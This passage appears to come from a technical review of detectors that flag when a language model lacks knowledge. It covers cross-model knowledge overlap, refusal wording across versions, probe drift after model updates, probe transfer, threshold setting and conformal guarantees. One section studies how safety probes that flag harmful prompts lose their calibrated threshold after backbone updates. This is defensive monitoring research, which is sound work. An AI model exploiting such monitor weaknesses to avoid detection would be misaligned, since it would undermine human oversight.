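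### How far one model's gaps predict another's

Aijaz and colleagues made the largest comparison, labelling 791,060 facts about Arab culture for five open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters, in Arabic and in English. The models lacked 67% to 93% of the facts, depending on the model and the language.

The overlap between two models' sets of facts is the number of facts in both sets divided by the number in at least one. For models from different families, the overlap was 0.75–0.91 for unknown facts and 0.16–0.61 for known ones.

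Much of this contrast comes from the size of the sets. If two models each lack 80 of 100 facts and their gaps are unrelated, on average 64 facts are unknown to both and 96 to at least one, an overlap of 0.67. For known facts, the overlap would be 4/36, or 0.11. The actual overlap was 1.1–1.6 times the chance level for unknown facts and 5–12 times for known ones. Models therefore share both gaps and knowledge more than chance would predict, although the ratio for unknown facts had much less room to rise.

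Aijaz and colleagues also used a list of facts one model didn't know to predict which facts a second model wouldn't know. The predictions had a precision of 76–99%, which is 4 to 22 percentage points above the base rate, and they found 79–99% of the second model's gaps. The facts were deliberately obscure, so precision would probably be much lower on everyday questions, most of which a strong model can answer.

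An upgrade within a family mostly adds knowledge. Gemma 4 knew 6.5% of the facts in Arabic at 12 billion parameters and 12.9% at 31 billion. In English, it knew 10.0% and 17.0%. The reported overlaps of 0.40 and 0.50 imply that the larger model knew about 85% of what the smaller one knew in Arabic, and 90% in English. Some of the apparent loss is noise, because resampling the same model reproduced only 93% of its "known" labels.

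In the other direction, the smaller model knew only 43% of what the larger one knew in Arabic and 53% in English. A detector that kept the smaller model's labels when used with the larger model would make few new mistakes by trusting old knowledge, but it would flag about half of the larger model's knowledge as missing and cause many unnecessary searches.

Even a different setting can change how many facts a model knows. When the 12-billion-parameter Gemma reasoned before answering, the share of facts it knew rose to 9.0% in Arabic and 11.7% in English. Anyone who turns reasoning on should treat the result as a new version of the model.

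### Knowledge boundaries as fingerprints

Models differ more near the boundary of their knowledge than on these obscure facts. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses those differences to check whether a company that resells access to a model is supplying the model it advertises.

The method sends the genuine model many obscure questions with numerical answers and keeps those that the model repeatedly answers the same way, right or wrong. It then sends the same questions to the reseller's model. It reports a mismatch if the reseller's answers differ from the genuine model's significantly more often than the genuine model's own answers differ when the questions are repeated.

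For four reference models, Fang and colleagues compared three kinds of question. The table shows how often answers matched the reference model's recorded answers.

| Questions | Same model, asked again | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Common facts | Stable | 78–96% |
| Near the boundary | 84–93% | 44–79% |
| Beyond the boundary | 39–45% | Also varied |

The method caught all 155 substitutions that Fang and colleagues considered economically plausible among 16 models, including all 12 between models of the same family. It raised no false alarms in 16 tests of a model against itself. It also flagged seven of 28 endpoints on six resale platforms. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's answers differed from its own recorded answers 4.3% of the time, but those from one endpoint sold under that name differed 47.9% of the time. The test doesn't establish why an endpoint differs, but it could alert a detector's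 owner to an unannounced model change.

These results are compatible with the large overlap in unknown facts. Two models can both lack a fact and give different wrong answers, which one study counts as shared ignorance and the other counts as a mismatch. The screening also favours differences, because it can drop questions on which a cheaper model agrees with the reference.

Together, the studies suggest that a detector built for an earlier model is most reliable about very obscure facts, which almost every model lacks. It is least reliable near the boundary of what the new model knows, where a detector is most useful because it is hard to guess from a subject's obscurity whether the model knows the fact.

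### Changes in how models decline

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) is the best-known early evidence that wording changes between versions. They put 100 sensitive questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The share answered directly fell from 21% to 5% for GPT-4 and rose from 2% to 8% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4's responses also shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140. When declining an offensive question, the March version of GPT-4 explained its reasons in a paragraph, while the June version gave a one-sentence apology.

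A change in how a model phrases its refusals can alter the measured refusal rate even when the model declines the same questions. For example, the 50-character filter in *Refusal Is Not Scored* would catch a very short refusal but could miss a paragraph-long refusal in unusual words.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a larger change. Earlier models had learned either to comply with a risky request or to refuse it, but OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give the most helpful answer its safety rules allow. GPT-5 may therefore answer part of the request or give general information without the dangerous details. Such answers are hard to recognise with a phrase list.

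Both examples concern sensitive or harmful requests, so they are only indirect evidence about how a model admits ignorance. But a model trained to be helpful in this way might respond to the question about Dayton with "The city archive keeps a list of mayors, which would settle who held the office in 1931." This reply doesn't name anyone, but it contains none of the usual phrases for admitting ignorance.

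The direct evidence on missing knowledge compares different models rather than successive versions. Aijaz and colleagues counted a model as hedging on an unknown fact if at least one of its eight answers hedged. Hedging rates across the five models ranged from 4.7% to 70.1% in Arabic and from 0.1% to 21.4% in English. The two sizes of Gemma had nearly the same rates, and Qwen3.6 hedged most in both languages. Some of the variation may come from the detector, which was a list of 13 phrases.

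A list of 31 phrases found only 56.4% of refusals across 32 models in an earlier test, so a list that works on one version may not work on the next. Probes for refusal may have the same problem, even though they don't use the text of the answer. Kazei's probe seemed to detect little more than whether the answer would begin with "As", so an update that changed the opening could make it useless.

### A frozen probe after an update

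After a model update, as on a new dataset, a probe can still rank prompts well even though its threshold no longer works. Shire and Kim (2026) showed this in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, using probes that detect harmful prompts. Their results are indirect evidence about probes for missing knowledge, but the same problem can affect any probe with a fixed threshold.

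In one study, each probe was trained on an old model, and its threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. The probe was then applied to the new model's hidden states with the same weights and threshold. Across 18 tests covering 16 updates, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten tests, fell by at least half in one and stayed between those limits in seven. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.006.

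The table shows some of the updates. Detection is the share of harmful prompts that the probe flagged.

| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Detection | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruction-tuned | 17.4 | 0.396 → 0.791 | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruction-tuned | 1.6 | 0.371 → 0.427 | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 0.738 → 0.365 | 0.978 → 0.973 |
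| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.3 | 0.773 → 0.839 | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.0 | 0.743 → 0.697 | 0.979 → 0.975 |
| OLMo-2-7B, final stage of training | 1.1 | 0.831 → 0.835 | 0.986 → 0.986 |

In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio is averaged over many random splits of the data, so it differs slightly from 15.12/1.01.) In the third row, the probe detected half as many cases as before, although its AUROC barely changed.

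Suppose, for example, that the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update raises every score by 1, harmful prompts still score higher than harmless ones as often as before, so the AUROC stays the same. But the threshold is now 1.33 standard deviations above the harmless prompts' mean, so it flags 9% of them. If the update instead lowers every score by 1, the threshold flags 0.04% of harmless prompts and misses many more harmful ones.

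The real updates changed both the average and the spread of the scores. A calculation using both came within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 57 of 63 tests, which included additional layers. A calculation using only the average did so in 46 tests.

The largest increases came when a base model became an instruction-tuned one. The later stages of training in two model families caused no failures. However, the input format often differed between these groups of tests, so the kind of update may not fully explain the results.

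What a model is trained on also seems to matter. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B for 25 steps on either general instructions or safety data. At the worst-affected layer, the false-positive rate reached 1.6 times its target after training on general instructions and 21 times after training on one of the safety datasets. Training a model to admit ignorance might similarly disturb a probe for missing knowledge more than other training would, but Shire and Kim did not test that.

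Thresholds that allowed more false positives held up somewhat better. With a target of 5%, the false positive rate at least doubled in five of the 18 tests and fell by at least half in one. More false positives are usually acceptable in a detector that triggers a web search than in one that blocks prompts, so the 1% results may overstate the problem for detecting missing knowledge.

### Why restoring the threshold takes new labels

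Shire and Kim found that choosing a new threshold from stored harmless prompts brought the false-positive rate back to its target. Across nine tests, the average rate was 0.98 to 1.02 times the target. The prompts needed no new labels, because a harmless prompt is still harmless when the model changes.

The same shortcut is less safe for missing knowledge, because the new model may not be able to answer a question that the old one could. Suppose an engineer has stored 1,000 questions that the old model could answer, and the new model can't answer 100 of them. A threshold that flags 1% of the stored questions would flag ten, and if the probe works well, most of those ten would be correct detections. The engineer would count them as false positives and set the threshold too high. To avoid this, the engineer has to run the questions through the new model and have a grader relabel them.

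Checking only the AUROC would usually miss the need for a new threshold. Across 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer, a check based on a large drop in AUROC or a low final score caught 1.9% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had at least doubled or fallen by at least half. A check that counted how many stored harmless prompts crossed the threshold caught 93.6% of those cases and correctly left 88.6% of the others unflagged.

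### From a base model to an instruction-tuned one

The ranking often stays the same because instruction tuning leaves much of a model's representation of facts unchanged. Du and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B using true and false statements, such as "The city of Seattle is in France."

Researchers first ran the model on a true statement and recorded its hidden states. They then ran it on a matching false statement, but replaced one hidden state with the one from the true statement. If the model became more likely to label the false statement true, that layer and position carried information about the fact. The maps of these locations in the base and tuned versions of Llama correlated at 0.98 or higher.

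Inserting a hidden state from the base model into the tuned model nearly always worked, but the reverse often failed. This suggests that the tuned model can still use the base model's representations but has also developed new ones.

Du and colleagues found a similar pattern for directions in the hidden states. The direction that separates true from false statements was very similar before and after tuning, and steering with the base model's direction worked in the tuned model. The direction that controls refusal of harmful requests differed between the two models and transferred poorly.

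This indirectly suggests that probes for facts would still work after tuning, but that probes for signs of refusal might not. A probe trained on both kinds of example may combine the two directions, so tuning would preserve only part of what it detects.

### Carrying a probe to an unrelated model

Moving a probe to a model from a different family takes more than a new threshold. Two models may represent similar information, but the first number in one model's hidden state has no particular relation to the first number in the other's. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The probes scored at chance, even though the two models have the same number of layers and hidden states of the same length.

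Their solution is to describe each prompt by its relation to a fixed set of other prompts, called anchors:

1. Choose several hundred anchor prompts and run the old model on them.
2. For each training prompt, compute the angle between its hidden state and that of every anchor. (Their main version joins the hidden states from all layers into one long vector first.)
3. Train a probe on these angles.
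4. Run the new model on the same anchors and compute the angles for new prompts in the same way.
5. Apply the old probe.

Suppose a prompt has the hidden state (1, 0) in one model, and two anchors have (1, 0) and (0, 1). The angles between the prompt and the anchors are 0° and 90°. In another model, every hidden state is rotated by a quarter turn, so the prompt is at (0, 1) and the anchors are at (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The angles are still 0° and 90°, so a probe on the angles gives the same score in both models.

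On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, a probe trained on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters reached an AUROC of 0.948 when applied to a Llama model with 70 billion. A probe trained on the larger model itself reached 0.960. The larger model's probe performed near chance on the smaller model, where even the smaller model's own probe reached only 0.682.

These figures are less relevant to missing knowledge than they may appear, because the probe predicts which answer option is correct, not whether the model will choose it. The 0.948 shows that the larger model's hidden states contain information about the right answer in a form the transferred probe can use, but not that a small model can predict which questions a large one will get wrong.

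The test closest to detecting missing knowledge used maths problems. Probes used the hidden states of the first 128 tokens of a model's solution to predict whether the solution would be correct. The average AUROC was 0.818 on the model that supplied the training data, and 0.780 on another model when Bakker and Louizos chose the most transferable source model in advance. But the transferred probe scored only 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. A probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B reached about 0.785, so the model's hidden states contained predictive information that the transferred probe failed to detect.

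### Rotating the probe

Another method is to rotate the probe to fit the new model. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) run both models on 600 unlabelled sentences, compute the rotation that best maps the old model's hidden states onto the new model's, and apply that rotation to the probe's direction. In the quarter-turn example, a probe that points along (1, 0) in the old model would point along (0, 1) in the new one.

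The tests covered 30 ordered pairs of six models from four families. When the label depended on the prompt, for example whether a request was unsafe, the rotated probes kept 94–99.5% of the advantage over chance that probes trained on the new model had. For instance, if chance is 0.5, a probe trained on the new model scores 0.79 and the rotated one scores 0.78, the share kept is 0.28/0.29, or about 97%.

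The results were worse when the label depended on the new model's behaviour. One such task was to predict whether a model would change its answer to agree with a user's mistaken view. For logistic regression, the AUROC was 0.82 with a probe trained on the new model and 0.62 with a rotated one, so 38% of the advantage over chance remained (0.12/0.32). For the difference of averages, the AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.71, so 75% remained.

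Part of the problem was that the prompts that changed one model's answers often did not change another's. No rotation can correct this, because the probe learned which prompts affected the old model. Whether a fact is unknown also depends on the model, so a probe for missing knowledge is likely to have the same problem, especially for questions near the boundary between known and unknown.

Alpman and Altun compared their method with the angle-based one on four tasks covering harmful or unsafe content, truthfulness and maths. The rotated probes had a median AUROC 0.11 higher with logistic regression and 0.19 higher with the difference of averages. More flexible mappings matched the 600 sentences better than a rotation did, but transferred the probe less well.

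The simplest probe generally transferred best, although logistic regression is often more accurate within one model. Logistic regression can rely heavily on small variations in the hidden states that help in the old model but don't correspond to anything useful in the new one. This resembles the overfitting that weakened large probes on new datasets.

For most detectors of missing knowledge, training a new probe is probably better than carrying over the old one. Alpman and Altun estimate that a probe carried over by rotation is worth at most four labelled examples from the new model for unsafe prompts, 21 for truthfulness and 57 for maths. An engineer who still has the questions and reference answers can have the new model answer them and grade the results automatically. Carrying a probe over makes more sense when the old training data are no longer available, or when a system needs some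 protection before the new labels are ready.

### A separate model that predicts correctness

Another way to handle updates is to have a separate model judge the answers. The model that produces the answers can then change without affecting the judge's hidden states or weights.

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to estimate the probability that a new answer is correct. The training data consisted of MMLU questions, eight models' answers to them, the name of the model that wrote each answer, and whether the answer was correct.

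They tested it on two models that contributed no training data, and on TriviaQA. The table compares it with a predictor trained on the model or dataset being tested, and with the untrained P(True) score. Each cell gives the AUROC, then the calibration error.

| Test | P(True) | Specific predictor | General predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model: Phi-3-mini | 0.643, 0.042 | 0.853, 0.026 | 0.876, 0.017 |
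| New model: Qwen3-32B | 0.861, 0.074 | 0.876, 0.022 | 0.877, 0.029 |
| New dataset: TriviaQA | 0.839, 0.155 | 0.895, 0.023 | 0.896, 0.105 |

Few studies test a trained estimator and a method without fitted weights side by side on new models. In one that does, the estimator was far better on Phi-3-mini but only slightly better on the stronger Qwen3-32B.

The general predictor performed better on a new model family than on a new dataset. It ranked TriviaQA answers as well as the specific predictor did, but its probabilities were much less accurate. Recalibrating them with 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced the calibration error to 0.031. Adapting a predictor to an updated model may therefore take less work than adapting it to a new subject, provided the questions stay the same.

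Xiao and colleagues also found little sign that a model can predict its own correctness better than another model can. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama would answer it correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. This agrees with the P(IK) experiment, in which estimators from two different models made similar predictions.

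A separate reader is limited by its own knowledge. Much of the general predictor's accuracy comes from recognising whether the answer is right, which a model with 8 billion parameters can't do for facts it doesn't know. If neither model knows who was mayor of Dayton, the reader has to judge from the kind of question and the way the answer is written. As the main model improves, a fixed reader may also begin to reject correct answers about facts that only the newer model has learned. The tests used multiple-choice exams and trivia, so they give little evidence of how often this would happen with obscure facts.

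### One observer for six models

*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) uses an observer model that reads the retrieved documents, the question and the finished answer. A linear probe on the observer's hidden states, averaged over the answer, then predicts whether any part of the answer lacks support in the documents. Because these hidden states come from the observer, the probe uses the same coordinates when a different model writes the answer.

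The probe was trained on 15,090 RAGTruth answers by six models and tested on 2,700 others. With the largest of four observers, the AUROC ranged from 0.811 for answers by GPT-4 to 0.916 for those by Llama-2-13B. Leaving one model's answers out of the training data lowered the AUROC by at most about 0.02. All six models date from 2023, so these results are weaker evidence about current models, whose mistakes may look different.

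These results also suggest that some probes scored near chance on RAGTruth in *PARALLAX* partly because of how they were set up. Rathmayr and colleagues found that averaging over the whole answer worked much better than using a single token, and that a probe with too little weight regularisation memorised the training data.

The probe has to be used with the same observer model it was trained on. There is no reason to expect it to work on another, and even loading the same observer at a different numerical precision reduced the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16. The probe predicts whether the documents support an answer, which is different from whether the model knows the answer. An answer may be true but absent from the documents, or match a document that is wrong.

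The threshold still depends on the model that writes the answers. At the default threshold of 0.5, the probe's F1 score was 0.763 across all six models, but about 0.40 for the two OpenAI models, which made unsupported statements in only about 10% of their answers. The same threshold could therefore be less useful for a more reliable new model, even if the observer ranked that model's answers just as well.

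## Choosing a detector, setting its threshold and rechecking it

Anyone who builds a detector has to work out what it should find, what access to the model it can use, how many labelled examples they can get and how much harm its mistakes would do. Answering these questions in that order helps, because each answer rules out some of the later options.

### Target and access

The table gives the detector that the evidence favours for each target. Each column adds to the access in the one before it.

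| What to find | Only the model's text | Token probabilities as well | Hidden states as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstentions | Phrase list if the prompt fixes the wording, otherwise a trained classifier or LLM judge | No change | No change |
| Unanswerable questions | Text classifier on the question | No change | Probe at the last prompt token |
| Unknown facts, before the model answers | Popularity cut-off or text classifier | No change | Probe at the last prompt token |
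| Unknown facts, after the model answers | Agreement among sampled answers | The same, or an entropy rule if sampling costs too much | The same, plus a probe if there are labels from the same domain |

The choice of detector for abstentions depends mainly on how predictable their wording is. In *Measuring What Matters*, Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) tested two public-facing chatbots for Singapore's government technology agency. The chatbots responded in noticeably different ways, and an LLM judge detected refusals better than the alternatives because the same judge could handle both chatbots.

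Sampling can be worth the extra computation for detecting unknown facts. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) compared several scores on six open models, though it tested the largest model only with scores based on token probabilities. On TriviaQA, agreement among ten sampled answers had an average AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.60 for a score based on token probabilities. On real Google queries, the figures were 0.81 and 0.59.

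### What labels can buy

An entropy or agreement rule can rank questions without labels, but its threshold is then a guess. A linear probe needs a few hundred labels, and a popularity rule with a separate threshold for each kind of question needs thousands.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, measured how much extra labels helped on 300 runs of a question-answering agent. With 25 labelled runs, two simple fitted estimators were better calibrated than the agent's own stated confidence in about three-quarters of resamples, and with 200 they were better calibrated in almost all of them. More labels didn't make the estimators better at ranking, because one only rescaled the stated confidence and the other used only the step number. A probe has thousands of inputs and can learn to rank from labels, but someone with only 50 or 100 labels should probably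 use them to set the threshold of an existing rule.

### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a city archive uses a language model to answer questions from the public and passes flagged questions to an archivist. A miss (an unflagged wrong answer) costs 20 minutes more staff time than a flag would have, and a false alarm costs 5 minutes. If p is the probability that the model doesn't know the answer, flagging saves time when

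p × 20 > (1 − p) × 5,

which means p > 5/(5 + 20) = 0.2. In general, the threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two costs.

This formula works only if the detector's probabilities are calibrated. Otherwise, the archive can add up the costs at each possible threshold on a labelled sample. In the earlier example of 100 questions, 40 were unknown:

| Questions flagged | Misses | False alarms | Cost in minutes |
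|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0 | 800 |
| Those scored 0.9 | 16 | 6 | 350 |
| Those scored 0.5 or 0.9 | 4 | 24 | 200 |
| All | 0 | 60 | 300 |

The archive should flag everything scored 0.5 or higher. If it switches to a model that lacks the answer to only 5 questions in 100, and recall and the false-positive rate stay the same at each threshold, a threshold of 0.5 still takes 200 minutes per 100 questions, nearly all of it from false alarms. A threshold of 0.9 takes about 88 minutes, so 0.5 is no longer the best choice, even though the time each outcome takes and the detector's ranking are unchanged.

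### The same detector at three error rates

The share of wrong answers can vary widely between datasets on one subject. In the medical test by Jafar and colleagues, the same small model got 6.2% of answers wrong on a patient forum, 71.5% on a set of exam-style questions, and 27.3% over all nine datasets. The next table shows how a hypothetical detector with 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate would perform on 1,000 answers at each of these error rates.

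| Answers that are wrong | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Precision | Unflagged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2% | 50 | 94 | 35% | 1.4% |
| 27.3% | 218 | 73 | 75% | 7.7% |
| 71.5% | 572 | 29 | 95% | 36% |

Precision is highest when the model makes the most errors, which is also when the system is least safe to use. At an error rate of 71.5%, almost every flagged answer is wrong, but so are more than a third of the answers that reach users. The assumed detector performance is also optimistic, since it corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.85 and the best medical probes in that test reached 0.69.

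A high published precision may therefore reflect a hard dataset. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports 85.2% precision for a detector that catches 56.9% of wrong answers and flags 29.7% of right ones. Three-quarters of the answers in that test were wrong. If only a quarter had been wrong, the detector's precision would have been 39%.

### How many local labels a check needs

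If a detector catches a share r of n unknown questions in a local check, the 95% margin of error for its recall is roughly

1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n).

For 80% recall measured on 100 unknown questions, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × 0.04, or about 8 percentage points either way, so the true recall could plausibly be 72% or 88%. The margin is about 16 points with 25 unknown questions and about 4 points with 400.

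The number of unknown questions matters, not the size of the whole sample, so checking better models takes more labelling. Finding 100 unknown questions means labelling about 140 if the model lacks the answer to 71.5% of questions, 370 if it lacks 27.3%, and 1,600 if it lacks 6.2%.

Labeling separate random samples of flagged and unflagged questions can save work. The flagged sample gives an estimate of precision, and the unflagged sample gives an estimate of the error rate among answers that reach users. To calculate recall, each sample has to be weighted by the number of questions it represents. Even if a sample of 100 unflagged answers contains no errors, the true error rate could still be about 3%.

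### Combining detectors

The simplest combination is a cascade, in which a detector that needs little compute classifies the easy cases and one that needs more classifies the rest. In the earlier test on 200 responses from 32 models, a phrase list flagged 57 responses, four of them wrongly. GPT-4o made two false alarms and missed ten refusals. If the list ran first and GPT-4o checked only the other 143 responses, there would be 28.5% fewer calls to GPT-4o. The cascade would make two to four more false alarms than GPT-4o alone and miss at most ten refusals.

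A detector that needs little compute can settle the questions it scores high or low for missing knowledge. The archive could flag questions scored 0.9, answer those scored 0.1 and send the 30 scored 0.5 to a second detector. If that detector had 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate on these questions, the time lost to mistakes would fall from 200 minutes to about 167. The second detector is worth using only if the 33 minutes saved are worth more than the compute for its 30 runs. The saving may also be smaller in practice, because questions that are hard for one detector are often hard for another.

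A system that should catch both unanswerable questions and unknown facts needs a detector for each, because confidence is a poor guide to whether a question can be answered. Wen and colleagues describe a general design with separate scores for whether the question is answerable, whether the model is confident and whether answering fits human values. The system abstains if any score is zero, and otherwise combines the scores with a formula the designer chooses. An average would be a poor choice, because high confidence could offset a low answerability score for a question with a false premise.

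Combining several scores for the same target gives mixed results. Rathmayr and colleagues combined their probe with another hallucination detector, which raised the average AUROC across tasks from 0.859 to 0.901. On answers from the two OpenAI models, where the default threshold had worked badly, the F1 score rose from about 0.40 to between 0.56 and 0.58.

The gain was much smaller in Kotte's experiments, which used logistic regression to combine scores such as agreement and token probability. AUROC improved in 23 of 34 cases, but by only 0.004 on average, and in one case with little data it fell by 0.154. Agreement was already far better than the other scores on most datasets, so they had little to add. It makes sense to try a blend only after measuring each detector alone, and to keep it only if it outperforms them on questions not used to fit it.

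### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Conformal methods use a labelled calibration set to choose a threshold with a guaranteed limit on errors. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to a model that can decline to answer. The score is the number of the model's sampled answers that agree with the chosen one. The system answers if the score is at least the threshold, λ.

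Let n be the number of calibration questions, and let L(λ) be the share of them that the system would answer wrongly at threshold λ. To keep errors below a limit α, the method takes the lowest λ for which

(n × L(λ) + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

With 99 calibration questions and a limit of 10%, this allows at most nine wrong answers. The added 1 is the next, unseen question, counted as a wrong answer. The chance of a wrong answer to a new question is then at most 10%, averaged over possible calibration sets.

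This limit is on the error rate over all questions, including those on which the system abstains. A system that abstains on 80% of questions and answers another 10% wrongly would meet it, although half of its answers would be wrong. Other versions limit the error rate among the answers given, which is usually what users care about. Showing with 95% confidence that this rate is at most 10% takes at least 29 answers, even if all are correct, because a system with a 10% error rate would get 29 right in a row with probability 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047.

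Some limits are out of reach for any detector. Suppose the model would get a share μ of all questions wrong. The best possible detector abstains only on questions the model would get wrong, and Kotte shows that even then the system has to abstain on at least

(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of the questions. For a 10% limit, this is 19% of questions when the model gets 27.3% wrong, and 68% when it gets 71.5% wrong. Real detectors have to abstain more often. Anyone planning to use a conformal method should therefore start by measuring μ.

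### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration questions and the new ones behave like random draws from the same pool. A change of domain breaks this assumption. In 16 tests, Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, with a 10% limit on errors among the answers given. The error rate exceeded the limit in 14 tests, and a method that adjusts its threshold as results come in did no better. These were hard tests, because the models got at least 40% of the new questions wrong.

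When a method is calibrated on one type of problem and used on another, its error rate can depend on which type it was calibrated on. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) tests a method that keeps the opening steps of a solution for as long as they seem free of errors, with a 5% limit on the error rate. The error rate was 14.8% when the method was calibrated on arithmetic and used on maths word problems, and 5.1% when it was calibrated on word problems and used on arithmetic.

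A threshold can fail when the mix of questions changes, even within one dataset. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, calibrated a single threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard science questions. They then raised the share of hard questions from a third to a half. Qwen3-4B exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials and Llama-3.1-8B in 32%. With a separate threshold for each level of difficulty, neither model exceeded the limit in any of 500 trials.

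Separate thresholds are therefore a good precaution when a system can tell which group a question belongs to, but each group needs its own calibration data, at least 30 questions in this study. A stricter version, designed to protect every group at once, reduced the share of questions that Qwen answered from 85% to 48%.

Another remedy gives more weight to the calibration questions that most resemble the new ones. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, tested this with 16 models and 272 pairs of exam subjects, using sets of answer options that should contain the right answer 90% of the time. Without weighting, several models fell short of 90% in more than half of the pairs. Weighting raised the median rate for every model but made the sets somewhat larger. It requires a batch of questions from the new domain, which can be unlabeled.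 It can't correct for a model that makes more mistakes on new questions that look much like the old ones.

A method can also decline to issue a guarantee. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) requires a system to answer a minimum share of questions as well as limit its errors, since it could otherwise meet the error limit by answering almost nothing. When the questions changed from Wikipedia passages to news articles, the method refused to certify any threshold. The version usable in practice certified only eight of 1,024 simulated settings, and none of those guarantees was broken. Refusing to certify prevents false assurance, but most users would still need to label questions from the new domain.

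### Rechecking for a new domain

1. Draw questions at random from the new domain, have the model answer them, and grade the answers. Check a sample of the grades by hand.
2. Calculate the share of wrong answers and the minimum abstention rate it implies. If that rate is unacceptable, the system needs a better model or a search step, because a new threshold won't help.
3. Compare the old detector's AUROC with those of an entropy rule and a text-only classifier. If it isn't clearly better, use the simpler method.
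4. Choose a new threshold from the costs, using part of the labelled questions.
5. Measure recall and the false-positive rate on the rest, which should include about 100 unknown questions if possible. Do the same for any large group of users or topics.

### Rechecking after a model update

1. Keep a fixed set of questions with reference answers, and run it through the old and new models before switching.
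2. Compare the share of questions flagged and the median score. This takes no labels and catches most shifts in a probe's scores.
3. Grade the new model's answers and relabel every question as known or unknown.
4. Read about 100 of the new responses, including the shortest, and count the abstentions that the phrase list or judge misses.
5. Retrain any probe on the new model's hidden states, then choose and test a threshold as for a new domain.

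If the model runs behind another company's interface, it may change without notice, so the fixed set is worth running every week or so.

### Signs of failure in use

A sudden change in the share of flagged answers is the easiest sign to monitor. At the 27.3% error rate, the imaginary detector flags 29% of answers. If the system handles 1,000 questions a week, chance alone would move this share by up to about 3 points in most weeks, so a jump to 36% needs an explanation. If the flagged share has also changed on the fixed set, the model or the detector has changed. Otherwise, users are probably asking different questions.

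When a model starts abstaining in new words, the phrase list and an LLM judge usually disagree increasingly often on a small weekly sample. A shift in all the scores changes their median, often before anyone notices a change in the answers.

A detector can also get worse without any of these signs. Suppose its recall falls from 80% to 60% and its false-positive rate rises from 10% to 17.5%, while the model's error rate stays the same. The detector still flags 29% of answers but misses twice as many wrong ones. Only fresh labels would show this, and they have to cover flagged questions as well as answers that users saw. Kotte proves that if a system learns only whether the answers it gave were right, no method can still answer questions and guarantee a limit on errors under arbitrary changes. A monitoring method that had labels for every question, including those on which the system abstained,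 stayed within the limit in all 16 tests, while the fixed threshold exceeded it in 14.
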